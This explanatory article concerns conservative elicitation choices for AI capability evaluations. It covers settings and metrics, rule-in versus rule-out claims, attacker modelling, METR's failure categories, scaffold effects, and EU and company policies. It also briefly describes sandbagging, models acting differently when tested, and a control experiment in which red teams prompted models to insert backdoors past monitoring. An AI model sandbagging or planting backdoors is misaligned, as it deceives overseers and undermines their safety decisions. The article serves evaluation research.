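# Setting conservative elicitation assumptions for AI capability evaluations when the worst case differs between metrics

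## What a conservative elicitation assumption is

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence model can do, usually with a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's attempts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that developers and regulators use these tests to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, and that other organisations use them to judge whether it could automate particular jobs. Tests for danger use tasks from fields such as computer intrusion or biology, and a high score suggests that the model could cause harm.

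A model's score on a capability evaluation depends not only on the model but also on the software through which it acts, whether it agrees to try, how much computation it may use, and how hard the evaluators work to get a good performance out of it. Evaluators have to settle all of this before the test begins. Conservative elicitation assumptions are the cautious choices they make to avoid understating a danger. One evaluation commonly yields several metrics, though, and a choice that is cautious for one need not be cautious for the others.

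### A cyber test of 100 tasks

Suppose that a laboratory wants to know whether its new language model could help someone break into computer networks. Its evaluators put together 100 practice tasks. In each task a simulated machine holds a secret string of text, and the model solves the task if it finds a way in and reports the string. (The laboratory and all its numbers are fictitious.)

A language model only produces text, so the evaluators need a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop for acting. The scaffold runs any commands in the model's text, returns the output and prompts the model for the next step. Building one involves many small decisions. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists how to construct the prompt, call tools, parse the model's output, handle failed steps, summarise a record that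 has grown too long, and decide when to stop.

Evaluators must also deal with refusals, where the model declines a task whether or not it could do it. Developers train commercial models to turn down requests that look harmful, and a request to break into a server looks harmful even when the server is simulated. One remedy is a helpful-only model, which the developer has trained to follow instructions without the usual training to refuse. The European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, states that evaluation teams should have access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and gives a helpful-only version as an example. Finally, evaluators must choose the reasoning effort, which controls how much computation the model uses while answering or acting. More effort generally improves performance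 and costs more, though the gain varies by field, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the government bodies in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

For a first run, the laboratory uses the standard version of the model with a simple scaffold and medium effort. The model solves 40 of 100 tasks. Before reporting "40 per cent", the evaluators read the records of the 60 failures. In 25 of them the model refused, and in another 9 the run ended because the scaffold failed to parse a sensible command. The model tried and failed the other 26 tasks. Only these 26 failures are evidence of what the model cannot do, and only at medium effort with these tools. The *Code of Practice* calls for an engineering budget large enough for evaluators to find and fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower the estimate.

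Some causes of a low score are harder to find in the records. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, names three. A model might deliberately underperform on the test, which is called sandbagging. It might keep some aversion to harmful tasks even after helpful-only training. Or it might imitate what a person would do when a less human strategy would have worked better. A refusal is usually easy to recognise, but a sandbagged task can look just like an honest failure, and any of the 26 could have been sandbagged.

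Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, using prompts, tools, scaffolds, extra computation or training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, gives examples such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and choosing the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. Evaluators use these methods because a skilled and malicious user could use them too. However, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that an evaluator may want only the level of performance relevant to the question at hand. Someone measuring everyday reliability, for instance, wants the performance that ordinary users will get.

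### Settings, metrics and worst cases

A setting is the full combination of model version, scaffold, tools, refusal treatment and effort used in a test. For example, "standard version, simple scaffold, medium effort" describes a setting, with the tools and refusal treatment left out, whereas "high effort" describes only part of one. The distinction matters because a score depends on the whole combination. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) makes this point about scaffolds, arguing that people often present benchmark scores as properties of a model when they reflect both the model and its harness.

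A metric is a rule that turns test runs into one number. The laboratory uses two metrics, the number of tasks solved and the number solved for less than five dollars of computation. It tracks the second because an attacker with thousands of possible targets cares about the price of each attempt. The laboratory can compute both metrics from the same runs, so changing the scoring rule changes the metric but not the setting.

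The hazard h_m(s) is the value of metric m under setting s, signed so that a larger number always means more danger. If the metric is the number of tasks solved, h is that count. If it is the number of minutes until the first break-in, fewer minutes mean more danger, so h is minus the minutes. Strictly, h_m(s) is the value that the signed metric would converge to over very many runs. A single batch of runs gives an estimate of it, so a difference of a task or two between settings may be noise.

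The worst case for a metric is the setting, among those considered, that gives the most hazardous value of that metric. "Worst" means worst for the public, even though the model performs best in that setting. With a finite list of settings, every metric has at least one worst case, but two metrics may have different worst cases.

The laboratory now repeats its test with the helpful-only version and changes nothing else.

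| Setting (simple scaffold, medium effort) | Tasks solved | Tasks solved for under $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 40 | 25 |
| Helpful-only version | **55** | **34** |

The helpful-only row is higher in both columns, so it contains the worst value of each metric across these two settings. An evaluator can report that row alone without understating the danger.

This is the situation that evaluators hope for, and it has a simple definition. A setting b is a bounding setting when

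h_m(b) ≥ h_m(s) for every metric m in use and every setting s considered.

In words, b is a worst case for all the metrics at once. The central questions are whether such a b exists for a given evaluation and how an evaluator could know.

The nearest idea in the literature concerns a single metric. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces an upper bound on the score that particular models will reach on some risk metric in a particular deployment. With one metric, the only difficulty is making the bound high enough. Adding a second metric creates a different difficulty, because the worst case can differ between the two. This difficulty appears as soon as the laboratory keeps the helpful-only version and increases the effort.

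| Setting (simple scaffold, helpful-only version) | Tasks solved | Tasks solved for under $5 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium effort | 55 | **34** |
| High effort | **68** | 19 |

At high effort the model solves 13 more tasks than at medium effort, but every task costs more, and many that cost three or four dollars at medium effort cost eight at high effort. High effort is therefore the worst case for tasks solved and medium effort is the worst case for cheap solutions, so neither is a bounding setting. The worst values, 68 for tasks solved and 34 for cheap solutions, form the envelope, which is the set of worst-case values, one per metric, each taken from its own setting. An evaluator can report an envelope even though no single setting produced it.

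The definition also covers only "every setting considered", so a bounding setting may stop being one if the evaluator adds a third metric or a third setting, such as one with a better scaffold. Removing settings or metrics can never have this effect, so a short list makes a bounding setting easier to find but less informative. A bounding setting also does not bound what people outside the laboratory might achieve with techniques that nobody there tried. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do. One response is to add a safety margin to the measured score, as an allowance for elicitation that the evaluator did not do.

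### When one setting is sure to bound the rest

Running every combination of controls is expensive, but evaluators can sometimes identify in advance one setting that is the worst case for every metric. Each part of the setting, such as version, scaffold or effort, is a control with a number of positions. If each control has a most hazardous position, meaning that moving the control there never lowers h_m for any metric m, whatever the other controls are set to, then the setting with every control in its most hazardous position is a bounding setting.

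The proof starts from any setting s and moves the controls one at a time to their most hazardous positions, ending at b. No move lowers any metric, so h_m(b) is at least h_m(s) for every metric m. Since s was arbitrary, no setting scores higher than b on any metric. The argument holds only if b can be run. If the developer supplies the helpful-only version only at medium effort, b is unavailable.

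The condition requires each control to move all the metrics in the same direction, and to do so however the other controls are set. The laboratory's second table fails the first requirement, because more effort raises one count and lowers the other. An evaluator who tests the controls one at a time will miss a failure of the second.

Suppose the laboratory builds a more elaborate scaffold, which makes the model write a plan, keep notes and check its work. The laboratory also adds a metric, the number of tasks in which the model gains a first foothold on the machine, whether or not it then finds the secret string. All the runs use the helpful-only version. With the simple scaffold and medium effort, the model solves 55 tasks and gains a foothold in 70. Raising only the effort brings these to 68 and 80, and changing only the scaffold brings them to 66 and 78. Each control alone raises both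 metrics, so an evaluator might reasonably combine the elaborate scaffold with high effort and call the result conservative.

Combining the elaborate scaffold with high effort gives 86 footholds and 60 solved tasks. At high effort, the model's long reasoning and the scaffold's plans and notes take up space in the same context window, the limited amount of text a model can consider at one time, so early findings drop out. The model gets into more machines than before but loses track of what it has learned there. The worst case for footholds is therefore the elaborate scaffold at high effort, while the worst case for tasks solved is the simple scaffold at high effort. Because of this interaction between scaffold and effort, there is no bounding setting.

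The numbers are made up, but the mechanism is plausible. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent and harness design, warns that a strong model may perform poorly under a harness that overloads its context window, and that more complexity is not always better.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary for a bounding setting to exist. For example, extra reasoning might make the standard version more likely to refuse a task because it resembles a crime. Higher effort would then lower the standard version's scores and raise the helpful-only version's, which breaks the condition, but the helpful-only version at high effort could still score highest on every metric. When the condition fails, the evaluator has to run the combinations to find out whether a bounding setting exists.

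### Strenuous settings and conservative ones

"We tried very hard", "our estimate is conservative" and "our decision is safe" are different claims, though it is easy to infer the second from the first and the third from the second.

A setting is strenuous when it puts a lot of resources into the model's performance, such as high effort, many tools or an elaborate scaffold. The evaluator knows this before running anything. A setting is conservative for a metric when it gives that metric its most hazardous value among the settings considered, which the evaluator learns from the results. The most strenuous setting the laboratory tried, the elaborate scaffold at high effort, was not conservative for the number of tasks solved, which it understated by eight.

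A setting is conservative for a decision when no other setting considered would lead to a more cautious action. This depends on how the decision-maker will use the numbers. Suppose the laboratory's rule is to add safeguards before release if the model solves at least 75 tasks, or at least 30 for under five dollars. At high effort with the simple scaffold, the model solves 68 tasks, 19 of them for under five dollars, so the rule requires no safeguards. At medium effort the numbers are 55 and 34, so the rule requires safeguards. Medium effort leads to the more cautious action, although it understates the total number of tasks solved by 13. If the threshold for solutions under five dollars were 40 instead of 30, neither setting would trigger the rule. Both would then be conservative for the decision, though neither would be a bounding setting. A decision can therefore be sound without a bounding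 setting, but only relative to its thresholds, and the evaluator may not know which thresholds a later reader will apply.

The cautious direction can also reverse. If a hospital wants to rely on the same model to find the holes in its own network, the dangerous mistake is to overrate it, so it would be incautious to use a score from heavy elicitation that the hospital's staff could never reproduce. The field also uses the word "conservative" inconsistently. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes most risk evaluations as "conservatively biased toward underestimating worst case risks", so that a conservative estimate is a low one. For Redwood Research, an estimate of dangerous capability is conservative when it is high enough to cover what the model will do in deployment. If a report says only that its elicitation was "conservative", readers can't tell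 which meaning applies, or to which metric.

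## Stating the claim, the actor and the direction of caution for each metric

An evaluator has to decide what claim a score should support before choosing a cautious setting. If a laboratory wants to claim that its model is too weak to need safeguards, the danger is that a score of 68 out of 100 tasks is too low, because an attacker might get more out of the model than the evaluators did. For a hospital that wants to rely on the model, the danger is that the same score, obtained with the same setting, is too high.

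### Ruling an ability out and ruling it in

A rule-out claim is that a model's ability stays below a threshold T, and a rule-in claim is that it reaches T. Let S be the set of settings that matter for the claim, and M the highest value of h_m(s) over all settings s in S. The rule-out claim is M < T, and the rule-in claim is M ≥ T.

Every score from a setting in S is a lower bound on M. A single score at or above T therefore establishes the rule-in claim, whichever setting produced it, leaving aside sampling noise and faults in the test. The rule-out claim needs an upper bound on M, so a score below T is not enough, because another setting might produce a higher score. The evaluator also needs a reason to think that the tested setting's score is close to M, or a safety margin to cover the gap.

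Some results support neither a rule-in nor a rule-out claim. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its then-unreleased model. This was a failed rule-out claim, which is weaker than a rule-in claim. OpenAI then gathered more evidence, and on 1 September *Path to Astra* made the rule-in claim that "with the right tools and access", Astra can discover new security flaws and turn them into working attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets, without a human directing it. The qualifier about tools and access is part of the claim. It means that Astra reaches the threshold in at least one setting but may fall well short of it in others.

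A developer can act on a failed rule-out claim without making a rule-in claim. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced models, published an example protocol in 2024 for testing whether a model could do harm autonomously. Under the protocol, a developer whose results leave open whether the model is below the threshold should run more tests or treat the model as above it. METR also suggests that developers should often respond to an early warning by pausing and building better evaluations, since the risk may turn out not to exist.

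The lower estimate of a model's skill is also the cautious one when a developer relies on that skill as a safeguard. Suppose the laboratory uses a second, smaller model as a grader to read records of customers' sessions and flag attempted break-ins. In a test with 100 known attempts, the grader flags 96 at high effort and 81 at low effort. The laboratory has millions of sessions to check and can run the grader only at low effort, so the cautious figure is 81. The claim is that the grader works in every setting in which it will run, so a single good score is weak evidence for it. For this metric, h is minus the number of break-ins flagged, which makes low effort the worst case. Testing every model at high effort may give a cautious figure for the attacking model, but it overstates how many break-ins the grader will flag in use.

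| Claim | What must be true | Dangerous error | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ability stays below the threshold | Every relevant setting scores below it | Score too low | High |
| The ability reaches the threshold | At least one relevant setting reaches it | Score too high | Low |
| A safeguard is skilled enough | It is skilled enough in every setting in which it will run | Score too high | Low |
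| A new model is no more capable than an old one | The new model's ability is at most the old one's | New score too low, or old score too high | High for the new model, low for the old |

The last row describes a common kind of test, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among AI developers, calls a relative capability assessment. If a new model scores consistently lower than one the developer has already judged safe, the developer infers that the new one is safe too. Similarly, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU Code of Practice that covers severe risks, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" if, among other conditions, none of its scores on the relevant benchmarks exceeds the older model's by more than a negligible error. The developer may then skip the independent external evaluation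 that the chapter otherwise requires. Weak elicitation of the new model or strong elicitation of the older model makes the benchmark condition easier to meet. The chapter requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information about the older model.

The Forum also describes bottleneck assessments, which test for a specific ability that experts think an attacker lacks. If an attack requires the model to find a flaw, exploit it and avoid detection, showing that the model cannot do one of these is enough to rule out the attack, provided that the attacker has no other way to do that step. Ruling the attack in takes evidence that the model can do all three, preferably in sequence. When the bottlenecks are uncertain, developers can instead run a threat simulation, in which one group of novices attempts a large part of the attack with the model and another attempts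 it without. The metric is then the difference between the two groups' success rates. This difference will be too small if elicitation is poor in the group with the model, or if the other group gets more help than real novices would have.

### Standing in for an attacker or for the model itself

A rule-out claim covers every setting in S, so the evaluator has to decide which settings belong in S. In the Redwood Research essay on elicitation, Clymer distinguishes two kinds of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what a human adversary could achieve by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning the model. Generalization-bounding elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do because something in deployment "unlocks" dangerous behaviour that did not appear in the test. In both, the evaluator replaces an untrusted human or model with a stand-in that is at least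 as dangerous.

Suppose the laboratory sells access to its model and also uses it to write code on the company's own network. To find out what malicious customers could do, the laboratory needs a red team, people who play the attackers. The team's scaffold, tools and effort should at least match what an attacker could put together, and its version of the model should be at least as compliant as any an attacker could obtain. Whether the red team is good enough then depends mostly on its labour and skill. Clymer gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they stand in for.

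With the coding assistant, there may be no attacker. The risk is that the model will plant a backdoor, a hidden way into the system, during ordinary work. The relevant scaffold is the one the company's programmers use, with its passwords and the monitoring around it, and the relevant effort is what the company pays for in daily use. The evaluator has to change the model's goal. Clymer describes an experiment in which researchers built software tasks with monitoring in place and a red team prompted untrusted models to insert backdoors. The researchers then conservatively estimated how many backdoors such models might insert in a real deployment.

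Testing one of these settings does not replace testing the other. The malicious customer may have a better scaffold and more computation, but the coding assistant has the company's passwords. A laboratory that tests only the customer's setting could therefore miss the most damaging thing its model could do, even with excellent elicitation.

In the second case, even a hundred skilled contractors writing excellent prompts may be unable to tell whether the model sandbagged. The evaluator needs separate evidence that sandbagging is unlikely, or has to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task to remove any sandbagging.

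### What the attacker can reach

The AI Security Institute distinguishes attackers by their technical ability to apply elicitation techniques, their expertise in the relevant field (which helps them write prompts and judge the answers) and their access to computation. These differences can matter a great deal. The Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as five to twenty times more training compute would. An attacker's money limits how much reasoning effort and how many attempts they can use, and their skill limits the scaffold they can use.

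An attacker's access determines which version of the model they can use and whether they can fine-tune it. That access depends partly on the developer's plans. METR's protocol ties the assessment to a specific action, such as storing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), using the model internally, deploying it, or building a larger version. The developer adjusts the measured score for what could happen after that action. For example, a developer that plans to publish the weights has to account for fine-tuning that other people might do.

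Publishing the weights makes the attacker much harder to represent in an evaluation. Clymer thinks a developer probably cannot build a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community, whose methods will keep improving. While the model stays on secure servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and respond if the model becomes dangerous. Once others have copies, a later evaluation may still detect the danger, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

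Even for a model on secure servers, this approach only works if somebody tracks what attackers can do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. Ten of the twelve scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring external changes, such as attackers' growing abilities or the falling cost of elicitation.

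Naming the attacker can also resolve a conflict between metrics. In the laboratory's test, the helpful-only version with the simple scaffold solved the most tasks at high effort (68) and produced the most solutions for under five dollars at medium effort (34). Suppose the laboratory uses the first metric because of a spy agency with one valuable target and a large budget, and the second because of a criminal gang with thousands of targets and little to spend on each. Although there is still no bounding setting, the laboratory can then make two claims that don't need one, the first about the agency at high effort and the second about the gang at medium effort.

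The conflict returns if one attacker cares about both metrics. A richer gang might attack every target at medium effort and then use high effort on those where that failed. If 4 of the 55 tasks that the model solves at medium effort are missing from the 68 that it solves at high effort, the gang would solve 72, more than at either setting alone. Running the two efforts in sequence is a separate setting, which the laboratory left out. An envelope therefore bounds an attacker who can switch between settings only if the evaluator has included the switching strategies.

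### What a model can do and what it tends to do

All the metrics so far have measured capabilities. The European Commission's chapter distinguishes these from propensities, which are a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways. Offensive cyber skill is a capability, while a tendency to use skills harmfully or ignore legal duties is a propensity. Clymer writes that he does not know how to draw the boundary precisely.

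Capability and propensity metrics usually need different versions of the model. Unwillingness can hide a capability, so evaluators often measure capabilities on a helpful-only version. A propensity metric measures willingness, which helpful-only training changes. Suppose a laboratory wants to know how often its coding assistant breaks into a neighbouring machine when nobody has asked it to. The helpful-only version might do so less often, because it has learned to follow instructions closely, or more often, because it has lost some of its aversion to harm. Either way, the result would not describe the model that programmers will use, so the laboratory should test the version it will deploy, in its deployment scaffold.

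Evaluators can combine the two kinds of metric, because

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

Suppose the deployed version attempts an unrequested break-in during 2 of every 1,000 jobs, and the helpful-only version succeeds at 55 per cent of break-ins when told to try. Multiplying the two gives about 1.1 successful break-ins per 1,000 jobs. This may be too low, because the deployed version might mainly attempt easy break-ins. Assuming that every attempt succeeds raises the estimate to 2 per 1,000.

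Generalization-bounding elicitation is more pessimistic still, because it has the stand-in try to do harm whenever it can, which amounts to setting P(attempt) to 1. The evaluator then doesn't have to measure a propensity that may be very hard to observe, particularly if the model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. The resulting estimate of 550 successful break-ins per 1,000 jobs could still be useful for deciding how much monitoring the assistant needs, but it would be a poor forecast of how many break-ins will happen.

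### Level and trend

The direction of caution can also differ between a model's level of ability and the rate at which successive models improve. METR measures ability by the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 273 days later.

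If the horizon grows from h₁ to h₂ in t days, and growth is exponential, the doubling time is

D = t / log₂(h₂ / h₁).

Here h₂/h₁ is 5.33, or about 2.4 doublings, so D is about 113 days. Suppose better elicitation would have raised one or both horizons by 25 per cent.

| Horizon raised by 25% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5 (minutes) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60 | 320 | 113 |
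| Later model only | 60 | 400 | 100 |
| Earlier model only | 75 | 320 | 130 |
| Both | 75 | 400 | 113 |

The doubling time depends only on the ratio of the two horizons, so raising both by the same proportion leaves it unchanged. But raising both by 25 per cent, about a third of a doubling, moves the forecast date for reaching any given level about 36 days earlier.

Someone who wants to rule out fast progress should worry about overestimating the doubling time. The cautious choice is then to elicit the later model fully and leave the earlier score unchanged, which gives a doubling time of 100 days. This also gives the highest level for the later model, so it bounds both metrics. But it is a poor estimate of progress, because some of the apparent improvement comes from the evaluators' own work. Someone who wants to establish that progress is fast should worry about underestimating the doubling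 time, and should prefer 130 days.

Evaluators can end up in the situation in the table's second row by accident if they improve their scaffold every year and never retest the old models. Using the same scaffold for both models is fairer, but the doubling time stays at 113 days only if the scaffold helps both models by the same proportion. A newer model may be better at using tools and gain more from them.

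The January values predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. The effect on the trend depends on how much each model's value changed. If the later horizon fell by the full 20 per cent and the earlier one stayed the same, the doubling time would be about 130 days, the same as if the earlier horizon had risen by 25 per cent.

### What laws and company policies require

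The EU chapter sets explicit elicitation rules for developers who sign the voluntary Code. They must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. At a minimum, their elicitation must match the abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. It must also match the context in which the developer expects people to use the model, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. That context includes the developer's planned products and any products it knows of that already use similar models. The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act lists these rules among the provisions that cover a model's use as an agent.

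The two minimum requirements resemble Clymer's two cases, with misuse actors in place of the human adversary and expected use in place of the model's deployment. The match is imperfect because copying the deployed scaffold does not reveal what the model would do if it were trying to cause harm. The chapter addresses this only through its general requirement to minimise deception. It also does not require one setting to meet both minimums, and the coding assistant shows why a single setting might not satisfy both.

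These rules all push estimates of ability upwards. For safeguards, the cautious estimate is a low one. A separate appendix requires developers to test whether their safeguards work as planned and whether attackers can get round them, including by fine-tuning and jailbreaking (prompting a model to defeat its refusal training).

According to Stelling and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 instead requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and allows fines of up to one million dollars for each violation of them, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. Each company therefore largely chooses its own commitments on elicitation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code, but its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

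OpenAI announced the second version of its Preparedness Framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025). According to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework treats any one-time elicitation of a frontier model's capabilities as a lower bound. If so, a single round of testing can support a rule-in claim, but it cannot support a rule-out claim without some further allowance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lists "Research Categories", areas of possible severe harm for which the company is still developing threat models and elicitation techniques. AI Lab Watch reports that sandbagging is one of them, so OpenAI's methods for the model's own behaviour were less settled than those for human attackers. These terms may soon change, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August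 that a revision was under way.

One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria is whether a company justifies its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match the efforts of potential attackers. OpenAI scored highest, at 90 per cent, for describing several elicitation strategies in detail. Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 per cent. Both acknowledge the need to match realistic attackers and list some methods, but give no quantities. Google DeepMind, Meta and the Emirati company G42 scored 50 per cent, Amazon scored 25, and xAI, Nvidia, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored zero.

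According to the same assessment, Anthropic's policy took account of widely accessible improvements that people can make to a model after training. Anthropic replaced that policy with a rewritten version in February 2026. The assessment also reports that Google DeepMind's framework sets no explicit criteria for acceptable risk from misalignment, meaning harm that arises from the model's own aims, because Google DeepMind regards its thresholds there as exploratory. Without such criteria, it is hard to say what a rule-out claim about the model's own behaviour would have to show.

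The scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, which may differ from what they do. The criterion also covers only the match with human attackers, so a company could get full marks without stating the direction of caution for any metric or considering what its model might do unprompted.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers had reported about particular models with the EU requirements. It found no mention of elicitation methods for the models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Google DeepMind's methods for Gemini 2.5 Pro varied by test, with 10 to 50 attempts in cyber evaluations and 50 retries in tests of deceptive behaviour. Anthropic reported using helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI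 reported using custom training, such as helpful-only versions, along with scaffolding and prompting "where relevant" for GPT-5, but did not specify which evaluations used which technique. Readers therefore cannot match each GPT-5 score to a setting or tell which scores could support a rule-out claim.

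## Choosing scaffolds, prompts and tools

After settling on a claim and an attacker, an evaluator still has to choose the software, instructions and tools the model will get. In 2024 METR published guidelines for these choices. They are meant to produce a score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further elicitation, without making the evaluator do all of that work first. METR presented them as informed guesses, and had not yet run a full evaluation this way or tested whether its categories of failure behave as described.

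### Sorting the failures

The evaluator begins with basic elicitation, which means training the model at least until it follows instructions and uses tools sensibly, then giving it the best scaffold available. The scaffold should at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and read their output, and work on tasks too long for its context window. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, METR tells the evaluator to use the highest-performing one. The evaluator can run several and take the top scorer, or run only some and explain why those should do best, for example because they led on a related benchmark.

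The meaning of "highest-performing" is only clear when there is one metric. At high effort, the laboratory's elaborate scaffold produced more footholds than the simple one (86 against 80) but fewer solved tasks (60 against 68), and METR's rule does not specify which scaffold to use.

The evaluator next runs the model on a set of practice tasks, reads the records of the failed runs and sorts the failures into three kinds. The evaluator runs the test tasks only after improving the scaffold on the practice tasks. Any failures that remain in the test runs need to be handled separately.

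| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, patch the run and continue, or count a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or fix it on the practice tasks only |

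A failure is spurious if it has an easy fix that works on almost any task, and METR puts refusals in this category. A failure is real if there is no obvious fix and nobody knows whether more work would help. A failure is a tradeoff if it has an easy fix for the task in question, but that fix may cause problems on other tasks. For example, a model that summarises its notes too briefly loses important details, but if its summaries are too long, it runs out of space.

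The tradeoff category already implies that evaluators should not expect one scaffold to be best everywhere. Suppose 60 of the laboratory's 100 tasks involve breaking into web applications and the other 40 involve moving through a network. The evaluators add an instruction to check every step. The model then catches mistakes in the web tasks, but it runs out of tokens on many of the network tasks because they are long.

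| Setting (helpful-only version, simple scaffold, medium effort) | Web tasks solved | Network tasks solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checking instruction | 33 | **22** | 55 |
| With the checking instruction | **41** | 16 | **57** |

The version with the instruction has the higher total score, but it understates the model's skill on networks by six tasks. If the laboratory reports the two kinds of task separately, neither version is a bounding setting for both. A better scaffold might remove the conflict by asking for checks only where they help. METR doubts whether a model can learn when to apply such a fix, and it lists overcorrection among the failures to expect.

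One of METR's two ways to handle tradeoffs is to treat them as spurious and fix them wherever they appear in the test. Here the laboratory would rerun each failed task with the other instruction and count it as solved if either attempt worked. The total would be at least 63 (41 web tasks and 22 network tasks), and higher if the two versions solve different tasks of the same kind. This suits a rule-out claim because it assumes the attacker always finds the right instruction. It gives weaker support for a rule-in claim because, although a real attacker can also retry with a different prompt, the first attempt may have set off an alarm. Counting a failed task as solved without rerunning it is weaker still, since the model might have failed at the next step for another reason.

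The other way is to fix tradeoffs on the practice tasks, or at least the five most important types of failure there, and then treat any that remain in the test as real. This produces one scaffold that other people can run, with a score that somebody has obtained. But the choice of scaffold depends on the mix of practice tasks. With the laboratory's mix of 60 and 40, the checking instruction raises the total. With equal numbers of web and network tasks, it would lower the total slightly, and the evaluators would leave it out.

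METR leaves the choice to the evaluator, so two teams following the guidelines could report 57 and 63 for the same model. A reader needs to know which method each team used.

Sorting failures into bugs and tradeoffs also takes judgement. METR classes a browsing tool's failure to display one website properly as a tradeoff, because adding special code for each troublesome site could fit the scaffold too closely to particular tasks. Most programmers would call the same failure a bug. METR asks evaluators to compare scores on the practice and test tasks for signs of such overfitting. It also says that discretion over which runs to exclude or repeat should never lower the total score, and treats a significant drop as evidence of gaming. That safeguard works for rule-out claims. With the grader that flags break-ins in customers' sessions, however, the temptation is to inflate the score, so the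 evaluator should worry about reruns that raise it.

### How much the scaffold matters

A scaffold that is fair for comparing models may be too weak for a rule-out claim. Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on a set of puzzles with the standard scaffold that evaluators use for every company's models, and 90 per cent with a scaffold its developer built for it. The 60 per cent figure is better for ranking models, since the 90 per cent figure includes the developer's help. But anyone who tested the model with only the standard scaffold could wrongly conclude that it can't score above 80 per cent.

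Even a single instruction can affect results, though unevenly. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) tested an agent built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on three benchmarks: ARC-AGI-3, interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover; AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths; and Terminal-Bench, practical command-line tasks. The experiment changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A small control program then told the agent to continue and reminded it of the goal, without giving advice about the task.

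The new instruction raised the mean ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.37 to 7.29 percentage points across four combinations of model and reasoning effort. On AGI Maze, it raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, with differences from −0.20 to +5.23 points. On Terminal-Bench, the changes were small and had no consistent direction.

In another experiment, Rodionov gave the agent seven tutorial labyrinths before the scored one. The tutorials lowered GPT-5.5's scores at both effort settings. With GPT-5.6 Sol, they helped at the lower of two effort settings and had small, mixed effects at the higher one. An evaluator who reuses an old scaffold with a new model therefore can't assume that the scaffold's features still help.

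The same paper shows how hard it can be to tell a real failure of the model from one caused by the scaffold, even after reading the failed runs. An agent designed specifically for ARC-AGI-3 did better than the general one, partly because of how it handled restarts. The general agent had instructions for restarting after a lost game but did not always use them well. When Rodionov made a small change to the scaffold, moving the restart decision into a simple script, the general agent made up roughly 34 to 60 per cent of the gap.

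Such gains might instead come from the agent doing more computation. An agent that stops and then resumes may work for longer in total, and the runs with improved game scores did use more tokens. Rodionov says the experiments do not separate better use of information from extra or differently distributed computation. A fair test would give the old prompt the same token budget as the new one.

The reason a scaffold scores higher matters for some metrics and not others. If the claim is about a spy agency with plenty of money, the higher score counts whatever the reason. But a scaffold that gains by spending more could lower the number of tasks solved for under five dollars, just as high effort did.

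Some scaffolds carry out most of the task themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), strong models wrote scaffolds for weaker ones. The study used four benchmarks that test whether a model can keep track of what different people believe. The strong model could practise on 5 per cent of the questions, and the researchers kept the rest hidden for the final test. The best scaffold raised the average accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini from 0.49 to 0.91. Scaffolding helped Gemini 3.5 Flash less because that model was stronger to begin with.

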